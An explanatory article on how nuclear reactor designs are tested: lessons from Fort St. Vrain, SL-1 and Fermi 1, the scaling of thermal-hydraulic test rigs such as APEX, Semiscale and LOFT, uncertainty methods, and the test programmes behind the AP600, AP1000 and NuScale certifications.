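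Fort St. Vrain also used helium and graphite, but at 330 megawatts it was about eight times as powerful as Peach Bottom. Its designers also put the core and the steam generators inside one vessel of prestressed concrete, and lubricated the bearings of the helium circulators with water, whereas Peach Bottom had used oil. A supply of clean helium was supposed to keep the bearing water out of the reactor, but when that supply faltered, water got in. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which reviewed the plant's operation for the NRC, identified the system serving the circulators as the major cause.

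At higher powers, the temperature of the helium leaving different parts of the core also began to fluctuate unexpectedly. Engineers attributed this to small movements of the tall stacks of graphite blocks, which opened and closed gaps that the gas flowed through, and they fitted devices to hold the stacks in place. The plant then completed its tests for fluctuations and briefly reached full power in November 1981, nearly eight years after its first chain reaction. A small core with shorter, differently shaped fuel could not have established how these stacks would move. An integral test would have needed many stacks at close to full height, with realistic gaps and gas flow.

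The moisture had more serious effects. On 23 June 1984, operators were reducing power because of water in the helium when rising pressure triggered an automatic shutdown, according to the owner's report to the NRC. Six of the 37 pairs of control rods failed to drop. The other 31 pairs were enough to stop the chain reaction, and operators later drove the six into the core. NRC's *Evaluation of Control Rod Drive Mechanism and Reserve Shutdown System Failures* traced the failure to the moisture, which had interrupted the flow of clean gas that protected the rod drives.

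The plant had a backup for this situation, a set of hoppers that could drop neutron-absorbing material into the core. In November 1984 workers tested one hopper and only half of the material came out. The owner reported to the NRC that boric acid crystals had formed on the surface of the material and stuck the rest together. Moisture had therefore impaired both the rods and their backup. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables safety systems that are meant to be independent.

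Component tests could have found each of these faults, but only under the right conditions. A new rod drive would probably have passed a test in dry helium. Testers would have had to use damp gas to find the problem, and they would have done that only if they expected the bearings to leak. The hopper test found a fault because the hopper had already spent years in the plant. A conventional integral rig would have helped little, because it reproduces flow and heat and would not normally include the chemistry of a backup shutdown system.

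Fort St. Vrain generated only about 15% of the electricity it could have produced over its commercial life, and it closed in 1989. The 1984 failure alone shut the plant down for almost two years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Another time, operators ignored moisture alarms because the detectors had been wrong before, and water ran out when workers removed them. A later review for the NRC catalogued 279 events at the plant between 1981 and 1989 as lessons for future gas-cooled reactors. Peach Bottom's good record had given little warning of these problems because the circulators and core layout that caused them were new, and a smaller predecessor provides evidence only about the features its successor keeps.

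### What one reactor can reveal

The troubles at SL-1, Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain had something in common: they appeared within a few years of operation. That is the sort of problem a prototype is good at finding. If a fault occurs at random at an average rate of λ times a year, the chance of seeing it at least once in T years is

1 − e^(−λT)

A prototype run for three years has a 78% chance of revealing a fault that occurs on average once every two years. The chance is 3% for a fault that occurs once a century and 0.03% for one that occurs once in 10,000 years. These figures assume a constant fault rate, so they overstate the chance of finding faults that appear only after a component has aged, such as the bowed strips at SL-1.

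A prototype can still help prevent rare accidents, because they often involve a common fault, such as a sticking control rod, that the developer can find and fix.

Devanney describes two more surprises at full scale. By his account, a 1972 test of the steam relief valves at Würgassen, a German boiling-water reactor, caused such violent oscillations in the water-filled chamber that condenses the steam that they did serious damage. US regulators had considered such a test unnecessary. At Super-Phénix, a large French breeder, startup measurements showed that engineers had greatly overestimated how strongly the control rods would slow the chain reaction. Both plants were already complete when these problems were discovered. The examples support thorough testing of the first unit, but they do not establish that a separate prototype must be built first.

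The US Navy built separate prototypes. For the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, it installed a complete reactor on land, inside a section of simulated hull surrounded by a tank of water. It kept building such plants for about two decades whenever a design departed significantly from its predecessors, according to Atomic Insights' *Can prototype nuclear reactors be licensed in the US under current rules?* The Navy eventually decided that full prototypes were no longer worth the cost for moderate changes. Its reactor program had one customer and a series of similar ships to spread the expense over, and few commercial developers have either.

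The hazard from a prototype depends heavily on where it is built. After the SL-1 reactor in Idaho exploded, radiation near the top of the reactor reached 500–1,000 roentgens an hour, and a photographer could stay in the building for only 30 seconds. The building was a thin steel cylinder with ordinary doors, but it held most of the radioactive particles, and few people were nearby. Fermi 1 had a much stronger containment building, designed to withstand an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, but more people lived near it, so an error in that design would have mattered far more than one in Idaho.

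Testing can also conflict with a prototype's other work. Fort St. Vrain was a commercial power station with customers to supply, and SL-1 was used to train soldiers, so stopping either reactor to investigate an irregularity interrupted that work. A reactor built only for testing avoids this conflict, but someone has to pay for it.

### Testing a prototype to destruction

Devanney proposes a government test park where developers could run full-scale prototypes away from the public and deliberately impose the failures they claim their designs can survive. "Prototypes should be tortured, not licensed," he writes. Regulators or insurers would approve a design only after it had passed. He complains that a developer currently needs a licence to build the prototype and results from the prototype to get a licence.

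The complaint is weaker than it was, because a developer can now seek Department of Energy authorization to run a reactor without an NRC licence. Atomic Insights describes another route, an NRC research licence, which is available if sales of electricity and other products cover no more than half of the reactor's annual costs. That limit would be ruinous for a plant costing billions but might be tolerable for a very small one. A commenter on the post warned that a developer might struggle to remove the NRC's extra conditions for prototypes when licensing the commercial version.

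Destructive testing has a precedent in BORAX-I, a small boiling-water reactor in Idaho that Argonne deliberately destroyed in 1954 by rapidly withdrawing a control rod. The explosion was larger than the experimenters had predicted. Argonne therefore knew what a fast rod withdrawal could do to this kind of reactor before it built SL-1 at the same test station, but SL-1's central rod still had no mechanical stop to limit its withdrawal.

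A single destructive test can also be hard to interpret. In April 1960, the operators of the Westinghouse Testing Reactor reduced its coolant flow to find out when the water would start to boil, and one fuel element melted. Nobody received an excessive radiation dose. Tardiff also summarized the investigation. Poor bonding between the fuel and its metal covering seemed a likely cause, and a check of about 100 unused elements from the same batch found dozens of defects. But with only one melted element, the investigators could not fully separate a manufacturing defect from inadequate cooling, so they could not establish the cause beyond reasonable doubt.

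Repeating the experiment would settle such a question, but a developer can hardly melt a full-scale core each time. Even at SL-1, a 3-megawatt reactor, the cleanup took about a year and a half. Severe tests on new reactors would also have missed some of the faults in these plants. The plates in Fermi 1 came loose in ordinary operation, and the boron strips in SL-1 deteriorated only after time under irradiation, so a test site would have to let its reactors age before testing them this way.

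Even in a test park, a full-scale prototype would be poorly suited to measuring how a known process behaves under dozens of different conditions. Those measurements require equipment that engineers can heat, cut off from coolant and restart the next morning, usually a smaller rig with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

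## How can a scaled-down rig stand in for a full-size reactor?

Shrinking every pipe of a reactor by the same factor changes the balance between gravity, friction and heat, so an exact miniature can behave quite differently from the plant. Scaling means choosing a rig's dimensions, power and pressure so that the processes that determine the outcome of an accident happen in the rig as they would in the plant. Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues (2023) point out in *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications* that a rig of full size, pressure and power is impractical. Some mismatch, called scaling distortion, is therefore inevitable.

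### Ranking the processes that matter

Engineers start with one accident and the quantity they most need to predict. When a water-cooled reactor loses coolant, that quantity is usually the highest temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel. A panel of experts divides the accident into phases, lists the physical processes in each, and ranks them by their effect on that quantity. The result is a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT).

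For a natural-circulation loop just after shutdown, a panel would probably rank decay heat, loop height and flow resistance as highly important, and heat loss through the pipe walls as minor. Trapped gas might rank low at first and higher hours later, once enough has collected at the top of the loop to slow the flow. Panels usually also score how well engineers understand each process. Processes that are important but poorly understood are the first candidates for testing.

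The table also determines how good the safety analysis code has to be. Under the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), which its staff follow when reviewing accident codes, an applicant needs a relatively accurate model of each highly ranked process and a detailed assessment of that model. Cruder models are acceptable for lower-ranked processes. NRC staff also encourage developers of new reactor types to use these tables early, when planning their research and meetings with the NRC.

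### A quarter-height loop

In a steady natural-circulation loop, the pressure that drives the flow equals the pressure lost to friction and bends. If the water leaving the core is ΔT degrees warmer than the water returning to it, and water expands by a fraction β per degree, then

g β ΔT H = F u² / 2

Here g is gravity, H is the height of the cooler above the core, u is the speed of the water, and F is a dimensionless number for the resistance of the whole loop. Dividing both sides by u² gives

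g β ΔT H / u² = F / 2

The left side is the Richardson number, which compares buoyancy with the momentum of the flow. If two loops have the same Richardson number and the same F, the forces in them are in the same proportion, whatever their size.

Suppose engineers build a loop a quarter as high as the plant's, fill it with water at the same temperatures, and match F. Because g, β and ΔT are unchanged, u² must fall in proportion to H, so the water moves at half the speed. It travels a quarter of the distance at half the speed, so each circuit takes half as long. The engineers can choose any flow area. If they pick 1/48 of the plant's, the volume is 1/48 × 1/4, or 1/192 of the plant's. The heaters must warm the flow by the same ΔT, so their power is 1/48 × 1/2, or 1/96 of the plant's.

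APEX, a test rig at Oregon State University, represents Westinghouse's passive light-water reactors. The university gives the rig's scales as 1:4 for length, 1:2 for time and 1:192 for volume, which determine the scales for flow area and power. At these scales, a plant loop that holds 192 cubic metres of water and removes 48 megawatts would become a rig with one cubic metre of water and 500 kilowatts of heaters, and an hour of an accident would take 30 minutes.

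The rig cannot also match the plant's power per unit of volume, and its own is twice as high (1/96 divided by 1/192). The water as a whole still warms by the same amount, because it is heated twice as strongly for half as long. But if the heater rods have the same diameter and spacing as the fuel, there are 1/48 as many of them and they are a quarter as long, so they have 1/192 of the surface. Each square centimetre therefore passes twice as much heat into water moving half as fast. The rods run hotter than the fuel would, and water boils on them differently. Engineers can use such a rig to find out whether water keeps covering the core, but they need separate tests on full-length rods to find out how hot the fuel would get.

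The designers could slow the rig down to real time by adding orifices (plates with a small hole) until the loop has four times the resistance. The flow speed would fall to a quarter of the plant's, and the timing of events and the heat per square centimetre would match. But the Richardson number would be four times the plant's, and steam and water might separate differently in the horizontal pipes.

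Designers can also keep the plant's full height and make the rig narrower, an approach called power-to-volume scaling. Events then take as long in the rig as in the plant, and the heat per square centimetre is the same. Engineers used this approach for most of the large light-water rigs. The table compares a full-height rig with the quarter-height rig, assuming both have the same volume and number of pipes.

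| Rig as a fraction or multiple of the plant | Quarter height | Full height |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1/4 | 1 |
| Flow area | 1/48 | 1/192 |
| Volume | 1/192 | 1/192 |
| Water speed | 1/2 | 1 |
| Duration of events | 1/2 | 1 |
| Power | 1/96 | 1/192 |
| Power per unit of volume | 2 | 1 |
| Pipe diameter | about 1/7 | about 1/14 |
| Pipe wall per unit of volume | about 7 | about 14 |

A full-height rig needs narrower pipes than a quarter-height one. A pipe 80 centimetres wide in the plant would be about 11.5 centimetres wide in the quarter-height rig and less than 6 in the full-height one. Rising steam can hold back falling water, and in a narrow pipe surface tension affects when this happens. Mascari and colleagues cite a minimum width for reproducing this process, which works out at 8 to 10 centimetres for water at atmospheric pressure, so the full-height pipe would be too narrow. It would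 also have more friction, which engineers can't remove, though they can add resistance to a wider pipe with an orifice.

Running a rig at lower pressure than the reactor is another compromise. APEX can operate at up to 400 pounds per square inch, or about 28 bar, according to *APEX Test Facility Description*, whereas a pressurized-water reactor runs at about 155 bar. Steam at 28 bar is about one-seventh as dense as steam at 155 bar. Experimenters can study the later, low-pressure part of an accident directly in such a rig, but they have to adjust for the difference when they study the beginning. Others replace the water with a fluid such as Freon, which can imitate high-pressure water at low pressure, but they then have to justify applying the results to a whole accident because boiling depends on the fluid's properties.

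### Deciding which distortions are harmless

Engineers can sort the distortions systematically with hierarchical two-tiered scaling, a method developed by the NRC scientist Novak Zuber. They first break the plant down into systems, components and fluids, and assign each a volume and a characteristic time. Then, working from the top down, they take each process and divide the time the coolant spends in a component by the time the process would need to change the coolant substantially. A process with a large ratio can determine the outcome.

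For example, suppose heat loss through the plant's pipes would take 100,000 seconds (over a day) to cool the water by ΔT, and the water takes 40 seconds to go round the loop. The ratio of circuit time to cooling time is 0.0004. The quarter-height rig has about seven times as much wall per litre, so its water cools seven times as fast, but a circuit takes only 20 seconds, which makes its ratio 0.0014. Heat loss is therefore three and a half times too strong in the rig, but it is too weak in both to affect the flow much. In an accident that lasts many hours, the loss can matter because decay heat has fallen by then, and some experimenters wrap the pipes in heating coils to compensate.

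Zuber's method then works from the bottom up. Engineers check that the formulas for the highest-ranked local processes, such as steam holding back water, are valid at the rig's dimensions and pressure.

In *System Scaling for the Westinghouse AP600 Pressurized Water Reactor*, Wulff and Rohatgi (1998) used a top-down analysis to compare the AP600 with three rigs, including APEX, during a one-inch break in a coolant pipe. They calculated the strength of 127 processes and treated 75 as important because each was more than a tenth as strong as the largest process it competed with. They accepted a rig's version of a process if its relative strength was between half and twice that in the plant. With two exceptions, at least one rig met this test for every important process in every phase of the accident.

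The factor of two is a convention. Mascari and colleagues report that engineers still disagree about how much distortion is acceptable, and that the available methods don't connect the size of a distortion to its effect on the quantity that matters, such as cladding temperature. The measurement of distortion is also open to dispute. Wulff and Rohatgi found serious limitations in earlier analyses of the same rigs by Westinghouse and the Idaho laboratory, and reached some conclusions that conflicted with those analyses.

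### From the rig to the plant

Engineers use a safety analysis code to get from a rig's results to the full-size plant's, rather than multiplying the rig's readings by a scale factor such as 96. The tests therefore have to show that the code remains accurate when the size changes.

Ideally, according to Mascari and colleagues, the code should correctly predict the same accident in several rigs of different sizes, and its formulas should also hold in separate-effects tests at different sizes. Where a rig distorts a process, the code should predict both the distorted version and an undistorted version seen in another experiment. When moving to the plant, the analyst should keep the formulas and coefficients unchanged and divide the plant into calculation cells as similar as possible to those used for the rig.

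NRC reviewers require applicants to run all the comparisons on a frozen version of the code, because even a small change can alter seemingly unrelated results. Applicants must also compare the code with all the important measurements, in case a good match on one results from errors that cancel. For instance, a code that overestimates both buoyancy and friction could predict the right flow in a small rig. In the plant, where the pipes are wider and friction has less effect, the errors would no longer cancel.

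The code scaling, applicability and uncertainty method (CSAU), which the NRC published in 1989, converts these comparisons into a safety margin. It covers three sources of uncertainty: the accuracy of the code and the experiments, the effect of scale, and the plant's condition when the accident begins. Analysts gather the data behind each important formula, estimate the formula's error at a 95% confidence level, and add a further allowance if the plant would operate outside the tested range. They then add up the errors and allowances.

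A hypothetical plant has a calculated peak cladding temperature of 900°C and a limit of 1,200°C, which leaves a margin of 300°C. If the allowances for uncertainty are 110°C for the code, 50°C for scale and 90°C for the plant's condition, they total 250°C and fit within the margin. If the plant's water also flows faster than in any test, and the analysts add 80°C for that, the total is 330°C and the case fails. The applicant can then run more tests, improve the code or reduce the reactor's power. NRC reviewers make this comparison because the combined uncertainty must be smaller than the design margin.

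According to an NRC guide, the law lets applicants analyze loss-of-coolant accidents with either a deliberately pessimistic calculation or a realistic one that includes its uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits. CSAU came out of research on these accidents, and engineers have since extended it to milder disturbances, according to a draft standard by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan.

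A method from GRS, a German reactor safety organization, combines the uncertainties by repeated calculation. Analysts run the code n times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from its plausible range. Each run has a 95% chance of giving a temperature below the 95th percentile of possible results, so the chance that all n runs do is 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 59, so the analysts can be 95% confident that the hottest of 59 runs is at or above the 95th percentile. The rule of three comes from the same equation, with p set to 5% here. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain, which makes the method useful for codes with dozens of them. However, the random draws cannot represent a process that the code leaves out.

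Regulatory Guide 1.203, which the NRC issued in December 2005, sets out the steps for companies that develop accident codes. They decide what the calculation must predict, collect the relevant tests, build the model and then judge whether it is adequate. According to the Federal Register (2006), the agency's review plan covers the same subject for its own staff. When companies objected to going through the full process for small changes to approved methods, the staff responded with a graded approach that lets applicants do less in those cases, and the NRC's advisory committee agreed.

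### Semiscale and LOFT

An early dispute at the Idaho test station was over whether a rig called Semiscale was too small to show much about a power plant. Semiscale was a simulated reactor with an electrically heated core, which engineers built to check their computer codes for a coolant pipe break. When a pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and much of the water flashes to steam. The emergency system injects cold water, which should run down the downcomer, a ring-shaped gap just inside the reactor vessel wall, and refill the core from below.

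In tests in 1970 and 1971, steam pressure held back the emergency water, and about 90% of it bypassed the core and left through the simulated break, which surprised the experimenters. Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests* records that engineers had to lower the safety margins they had assumed. The Semiscale scientists travelled to Washington for hearings held by the Atomic Energy Commission, according to a history by Idaho National Laboratory.

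There were good reasons to doubt that a power plant would behave the same way as Semiscale. Semiscale's core was only nine inches high, and each litre of water in its narrow passages touched far more hot metal than it would in a plant. This produced extra steam, which pushed the water back. The project's engineers had warned that the differences ruled out direct extrapolation, and that the tests were only for developing and checking methods of analysis.

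The result was still a concern despite that warning. A code meant to predict the behavior of a power plant should also work for a small rig, and the bypass had surprised the engineers. They couldn't know whether the effect their methods had missed mattered only at small scale. The rules that followed the hearings therefore require an applicant who uses the pessimistic kind of calculation to treat all the emergency water injected during the bypass period as lost.

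The Idaho station was also preparing a much larger experiment, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a 50-megawatt reactor with nuclear fuel that operators could put through a pipe break. It came too late to settle the argument. Its completion date slipped to 1971 and then past 1973, partly because the contractors could not get the main pump and heat exchangers on schedule. LOFT's first large-break test with a nuclear core took place in December 1978. Emergency water reached the core, and the cladding stayed well below the 2,200°F limit. Engineers had predicted LOFT's behaviour with computer models (Idaho National Laboratory), so each test also checked those models.

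LOFT was still shorter than a commercial reactor and had fewer coolant loops, so its success did not carry over directly either. The German Upper Plenum Test Facility, a separate-effects rig, later reproduced the relevant parts of a reactor vessel at full size. In a narrow downcomer, steam can fill the whole ring and push the water back everywhere, but in a full-size one, steam can stream up beside the broken pipe while water falls on the opposite side. Mascari and colleagues conclude from the research on bypass that flow patterns can change at larger sizes in ways that extrapolation from small rigs would not predict. The Semiscale tests had revealed a real process but probably exaggerated it.

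### Processes nobody listed, and codes fitted to one rig

The ranking table is the weakest point in the method. If the experts leave a process out, nobody models it, installs an instrument to measure it or designs a test around it. A panel ranking the processes in Fermi 1 would have had little reason to list a loose zirconium plate. The risk is greatest for new types such as molten salt reactors, which have little history for a panel to draw on. Even for passive light-water reactors, engineers needed new experiments and found that familiar processes could rank differently.

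Integral tests offer some protection against overlooking a process, because a process can appear in a rig whether or not anyone listed it, as the bypass in Semiscale did. But the rig's instruments have to be in the right places to reveal the cause.

The scaling analysis also depends on formulas that may be unreliable at full size. Mascari and colleagues note that many charts of how steam and water flow together come from experiments with air and water in small pipes at low pressure. Engineers who use such a chart to decide whether a rig is big enough are relying on the kind of extrapolation they are trying to check.

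A code can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose analysts adjust a flow-resistance coefficient until the code matches one rig, but the mismatch came from heat escaping through the rig's walls. The code will then match that rig and mispredict a larger one, where heat loss has less effect. Freezing the code after the adjustment does not prevent this error.

The best way to guard against scaling errors is a counterpart test, in which experimenters run the same accident in rigs of different sizes. Five full-height rigs, with volumes from 1/712 to 1/48 of their reference plants, simulated the same kind of small pipe break and gave similar overall results. A code fitted to the smallest rig would have had to predict the results of the other four without further adjustment. But Mascari and colleagues caution that the agreement is not guaranteed above 1/48 of a plant's volume. Data from operating plants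 are full-scale, but plants have too few instruments to check individual models, so the NRC generally accepts their data only as supporting evidence.

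## What did the tests behind the AP600, AP1000 and NuScale reactors show?

In the 1990s Westinghouse took the AP600, a light-water reactor of about 600 megawatts, through the first NRC certification of a design with passive emergency cooling. Westinghouse applied in June 1992 and the NRC staff finished its review in September 1998, according to *Final Rule -- AP600 Design Certification* (Travers, 1999), a paper to the NRC's commissioners. No utility built an AP600, but Westinghouse used its tests to support the larger AP1000, which now runs in China and the United States. NuScale Power later won approval for a much smaller reactor that has no coolant pumps. All three designs use conventional fuel in ordinary water, so decades of operating experience applied to them. Their passive cooling still needed new experiments, and reviewers found gaps in the evidence for the AP1000 and NuScale.

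### How the AP600 cools itself after a leak

A small break in a coolant pipe is the hardest test of the passive systems because nearly all of them have to work, and in sequence. After the break, the reactor shuts down and the coolant pumps stop. Natural circulation carries decay heat first to the steam generators, then to the passive residual heat exchanger. This exchanger is a bundle of C-shaped tubes inside the refuelling water tank, a large tank of cold water in the containment building.

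Two core makeup tanks full of cold water and boric acid sit above the reactor. A pipe joins the top of each tank to a cold leg, one of the pipes that return water to the reactor vessel. Hot water rises into the tank and pushes cold water down into the vessel. Once the cold leg has emptied enough for steam to enter the tank, the remaining water drains by gravity. Accumulators, tanks pressurized with gas, add more water as the reactor's pressure falls.

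Gravity alone can't push water into a reactor at full pressure. A tank whose surface is ten metres above the vessel's inlet pushes with about 1 bar, and the reactor normally runs at about 155 bar. The AP600 therefore has to vent steam to lower the pressure. When a makeup tank has drained to 67.5% level, valves begin to open in three stages and release steam into the refuelling water tank through a sparger, a pipe with many small holes. At 20%, large fourth-stage valves open on the hot legs, the pipes that carry hot water out of the vessel, and vent them directly into the containment. The pressure then drops far enough for the refuelling water tank to drain into the vessel.

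Once that tank is empty, water collected at the bottom of the containment flows back into the vessel. Steam from the core condenses on the inside of the steel containment wall, while a film of water and a draught of air cool the outside.

According to *NRC Confirmatory AP600 Safety System Phase I Testing* (Rhee, Kukita and Schultz, 1995), this sequence worried the NRC because the forces driving the flow are weak, as in any natural-circulation loop. Engineers also had not checked their codes well enough at low pressure, or in a system where water can take several paths at once.

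### What the AP600 tests covered

Westinghouse's *Conclusions and Application of Scaling Studies* (2001) describes each part of the programme, and the *AP1000 Design Control Document* adds some of the dimensions. The table leaves out the runs that only checked the equipment.

| Tests | Size compared with the AP600 | Pressure | Runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core makeup tank, Pennsylvania | 1/8 diameter, 1/2 height | Up to about 154 bar | 40 | Simple equations for mass and energy predicted the draining well |
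| Venting stages 1–3, Italy | Full size | Up to operating pressure | 26 with the real valve layout | The sparger worked at every flow rate |
| Containment cooling, several sites | From 1/800 site models to a full-size eighth of the dome | Up to a few bar | 9 separate programmes | Evaporation removed at least as much heat as expected |
| SPES-2, Italy | Full height, 1/395 volume | Full | 11 | The core stayed under water in every run |
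| APEX, Oregon, for Westinghouse | 1/4 height, 1/192 volume | Up to 28 bar | 25 | The core stayed under water in every accident the plant must withstand by design |
| APEX, Oregon, for the NRC | Same rig, slightly altered | Up to 28 bar | More than 40 | The safety systems coped with several failures at once |
| ROSA, Japan, for the NRC | Full height, 1/30 volume | Full | 14 | No danger of the core overheating |

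The three integral rigs made up for each other's weaknesses. SPES-2 reproduced the early, high-pressure part of an accident, but its fourth-stage vents were too large, and it did not simulate the later return of water from the containment floor. APEX suited the low-pressure part. ROSA has about 13 times the volume of SPES-2, so a code that matched results from both had also been tested at two scales.

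SPES-2 also needed a special tank design to avoid a single distortion. A small tank built to hold full pressure needs thick walls, and thick cold walls condense far more steam per litre of water than the plant's tanks would. The designers put a thin-walled tank inside a pressure vessel and filled the gap with gas at about 70 bar, so that the thin wall carried less of the load.

### Surprises and design changes

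Most of the recorded design changes came from cheap component tests. Westinghouse built a one-sixth-scale slice of the containment's cooling-air path out of plywood and sheet metal and found the greatest resistance at the bottom, where the air turns 180 degrees. Rounding the inlet and streamlining the support posts cut the total resistance by 45%. Wind-tunnel tests on 1/100-scale models showed that air inlets on the roof could act as a chimney and oppose the cooling flow. Engineers put the inlets at the top of the side walls instead, where wind from any direction increases the flow.

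On a full-size model of one-eighth of the containment dome, water covered more than 65% of the steel at high flow but less than 40% at low flow. The low coverage mattered because the water supply dwindles over the three days after an accident. Westinghouse added a device to spread the water and tested the final version on the same model.

A steam diffuser in the core makeup tank bent out of shape during a preliminary run. Westinghouse attributed the damage to high-pressure steam entering an empty tank under conditions outside the design limits, and reported that other diffusers withstood more realistic tests. In those tests, the diffuser limited mixing to about the top 12 inches of water.

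For the heat exchanger, Westinghouse had tested only three straight vertical tubes, although the AP600's tubes are C-shaped and partly horizontal. To find out whether this mattered, the company predicted selected results from ROSA, which had a C-shaped bundle, without seeing them first. The predictions were good enough for the NRC to accept the straight-tube formula.

The integral tests showed behaviour that none of the component tests could have produced. In ROSA, circulation warmed the water at the top of the makeup tanks before steam reached it, which prevented the violent condensation that engineers had feared. Rhee and colleagues picked out three other effects for closer study: pressure oscillations and water hammer (a shock wave in a pipe) caused by condensing steam, a steep temperature difference in the cold leg where the heat exchanger returns its water, and oscillations throughout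 the system that began soon after the fourth-stage valves opened. The system-wide oscillations lasted until cold water from the refuelling tank had greatly reduced the boiling in the core.

Minor condensation shocks also occurred in APEX, near the top of the downcomer. Westinghouse estimated that such a shock in the real plant would stay below 150 pounds per square inch, and the affected parts are designed to withstand 400. The company therefore relied on calculation to address the shocks and did not change the vessel.

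The NRC ran its own AP600 tests to have an independent check on Westinghouse's codes and on its own, although it did not need them to certify the design. It paid for the changes to Japan's ROSA rig under a research agreement described in *ROSA/AP600 testing*. Westinghouse enlarged the AP600's refuelling water tank just after the rig's version had been installed, which left the rig's tank about 34% too small. The experimenters ran an extra test to see how much difference this made.

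### Stretching the AP600 tests to the AP1000

The AP1000 keeps the AP600's layout but produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat instead of 1,933, so Westinghouse enlarged the passive systems. The heat exchanger, for example, has about 22% more surface area. Westinghouse argued that it needed no new test programme. It compared both plants with the existing test rigs and concluded in 2001 that for every important phase of a small-break accident, at least one rig represented the AP1000 well enough.

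NRC staff ran their own scaling analysis and, in *Applicability of AP600 Standard Plant Design Analysis Codes, Test Program and Exemptions* (2002), accepted the AP600 tests and codes for the AP1000 with six exceptions. The most serious exception concerned the minutes after the fourth-stage valves open and before the refuelling water tank starts to drain, when the vessel holds less water than at any other point in the accident.

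During this period, steam rushes along the hot legs above a layer of water and up into the vent pipes. If it moves fast enough, it picks up water and carries it out of the reactor, a process called entrainment. The reactor loses water it needs, and the mixture meets more resistance in the vent than steam alone would, so the pressure falls more slowly and the refuelling water tank starts to drain later.

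Westinghouse estimated when entrainment starts from a formula based on earlier experiments:

Fr = 5.7 (h/d)^1.5

Here h is the distance from the water surface to the top of the hot leg, d is the diameter of the vent pipe, and Fr is a Froude number, which compares the momentum of the steam with the pull of gravity on the water. Entrainment begins when the surface rises to within h of the top. For a steam flow Q at a given pressure, Fr is proportional to Q/d^2.5, and solving for h gives

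h ∝ (Q/d)^(2/3)

The AP1000's core power is 75% higher than the AP600's. If steam flow through the vents rises in proportion, h grows by a factor of (1.75/1.5)^(2/3), or about 1.11, because the AP1000's vent pipes are 1.5 times as wide (18 inches instead of 12). On this formula, the wider vents cancel most of the effect of the extra steam, and entrainment starts at almost the same water level in both reactors. Westinghouse calculated a value for APEX that was 0.69 of the AP1000 value, within the company's accepted range of 0.5 to 2.

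The staff objected that the formula might not hold for the AP1000 because it came from experiments in which the vent was less than a tenth as wide as the main pipe. The AP1000's vents are about half as wide as its 31-inch hot legs. Other methods of estimating entrainment suggested that it would start at lower water levels in the AP1000 than in any of the rigs. The staff also found that steam would lift more water out of the pool above the core than it had in the rigs, a process that Westinghouse's analysis of local effects had left out. Westinghouse replied that APEX had already shown significant entrainment and that no more data were needed.

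Engineers then modified APEX to represent the AP1000. The NRC sponsored eight tests there of accidents more severe than those the plant must be designed to withstand, and these confirmed that entrainment was significant. The agency issued its *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP1000 Standard Design* in September 2004. Full-size measurements came much later, from extra startup tests on the first units, which the OECD NEA has described.

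Two more of the six exceptions came from data that Westinghouse already had. The first was that its formula for boiling around the heat exchanger tubes overestimated the heat removed when the heat flow was high. The AP1000's exchanger would work closer to those conditions than the AP600's, so the company had to justify a correction. The second was that the one-eighth-scale containment rig gave valid results only for steady conditions. The staff had known this since the AP600 review and restricted how Westinghouse could use the data.

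### NuScale's rigs

NuScale's reactor, called a module, has its core, steam generator and pressurizer in one tall vessel. Water heated in the core rises through a central channel, the riser, and sinks past the steam generator. This natural circulation cools the core in normal operation as well as in accidents. A steel containment vessel surrounds the module, and both stand in a pool. If the emergency valves open, steam fills the containment and condenses on its cold wall, and the water runs back into the reactor.

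NuScale's integral rig, at Oregon State University, is about a third of the module's height and 1/255 of its volume, with electric heaters in place of fuel. Unlike in APEX, events in the rig unfold at the same speed as in the plant, so the 160 megawatts of heat in the company's first design scale down to about 630 kilowatts. Tests there included pipe breaks, emergency valves opening by mistake and long periods of passive cooling. NuScale compared the results with those of its safety analysis code.

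Two other programmes studied processes the rig was too small to reproduce properly. In NuScale's steam generators, water boils inside long tubes that coil around the riser, whereas in most pressurized-water reactors it boils on the outside of the tubes. The SIET laboratory in Piacenza, which had run SPES-2, tested electrically heated coiled tubes, then a bundle of 252 tubes with hot water flowing over them as in the reactor.

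NuScale also had to measure the critical heat flux, the rate of heat flow at which a film of steam covers a fuel rod and its temperature jumps. This limit is lower when water flows more slowly, and natural circulation moves water through NuScale's core much more slowly than in a conventional reactor. The company therefore had heated rod bundles tested in Canada and Germany over the range of conditions it expected. Westinghouse had faced a mild form of the problem with the AP600 and had run tests on a 25-rod heated bundle at Columbia University to extend its critical heat flux formula to slower flow.

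### Density-wave oscillations

Boiling inside long parallel tubes can make the flow in them unstable. If the flow into one tube briefly dips, less water moves up the tube. When the dip reaches the upper part, where fast steam causes most of the friction, the resistance there falls. All the tubes open into the same chambers at both ends, so the pressure difference across each tube stays the same. The lower resistance at the top therefore leaves more of that pressure to push water in at the bottom, and the inlet flow rises. Because the dip takes several seconds to travel up the tube, this correction comes late and overshoots, causing a surge and then another dip.

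These are density-wave oscillations. Flow in neighbouring tubes can swing in opposite directions while the total hardly changes, so a meter on the common supply pipe might not detect them. Large swings can reverse the flow at a tube's inlet. Repeated heating and cooling can then damage the tubes, which separate the radioactive reactor water from the steam that goes to the turbine. The standard remedy is a narrow restriction at each inlet, where friction responds immediately to a change in flow and damps the swing. NuScale included these restrictions in its design, but the NRC was not satisfied with the company's method for calculating how severe the oscillations could become and what loads they would put on the tubes.

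### Issues left open in 2020

In August 2020, Margaret Doane, the NRC's executive director for operations, said staff supported certifying the NuScale design with three exclusions, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. The exclusions were the shield wall, possible leakage from the containment through the system that monitors combustible gas, and the ability of the steam generator tubes to stay intact and leak-tight. Certification normally settles a safety question for every later plant that uses the design, but an exclusion leaves the question to the company that wants to build the plant.

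The NRC rule *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), which took effect on 21 February 2023, still left out all three. Only the steam generator problem was mainly a lack of test evidence. The other two concerned design details that an applicant could finish later.

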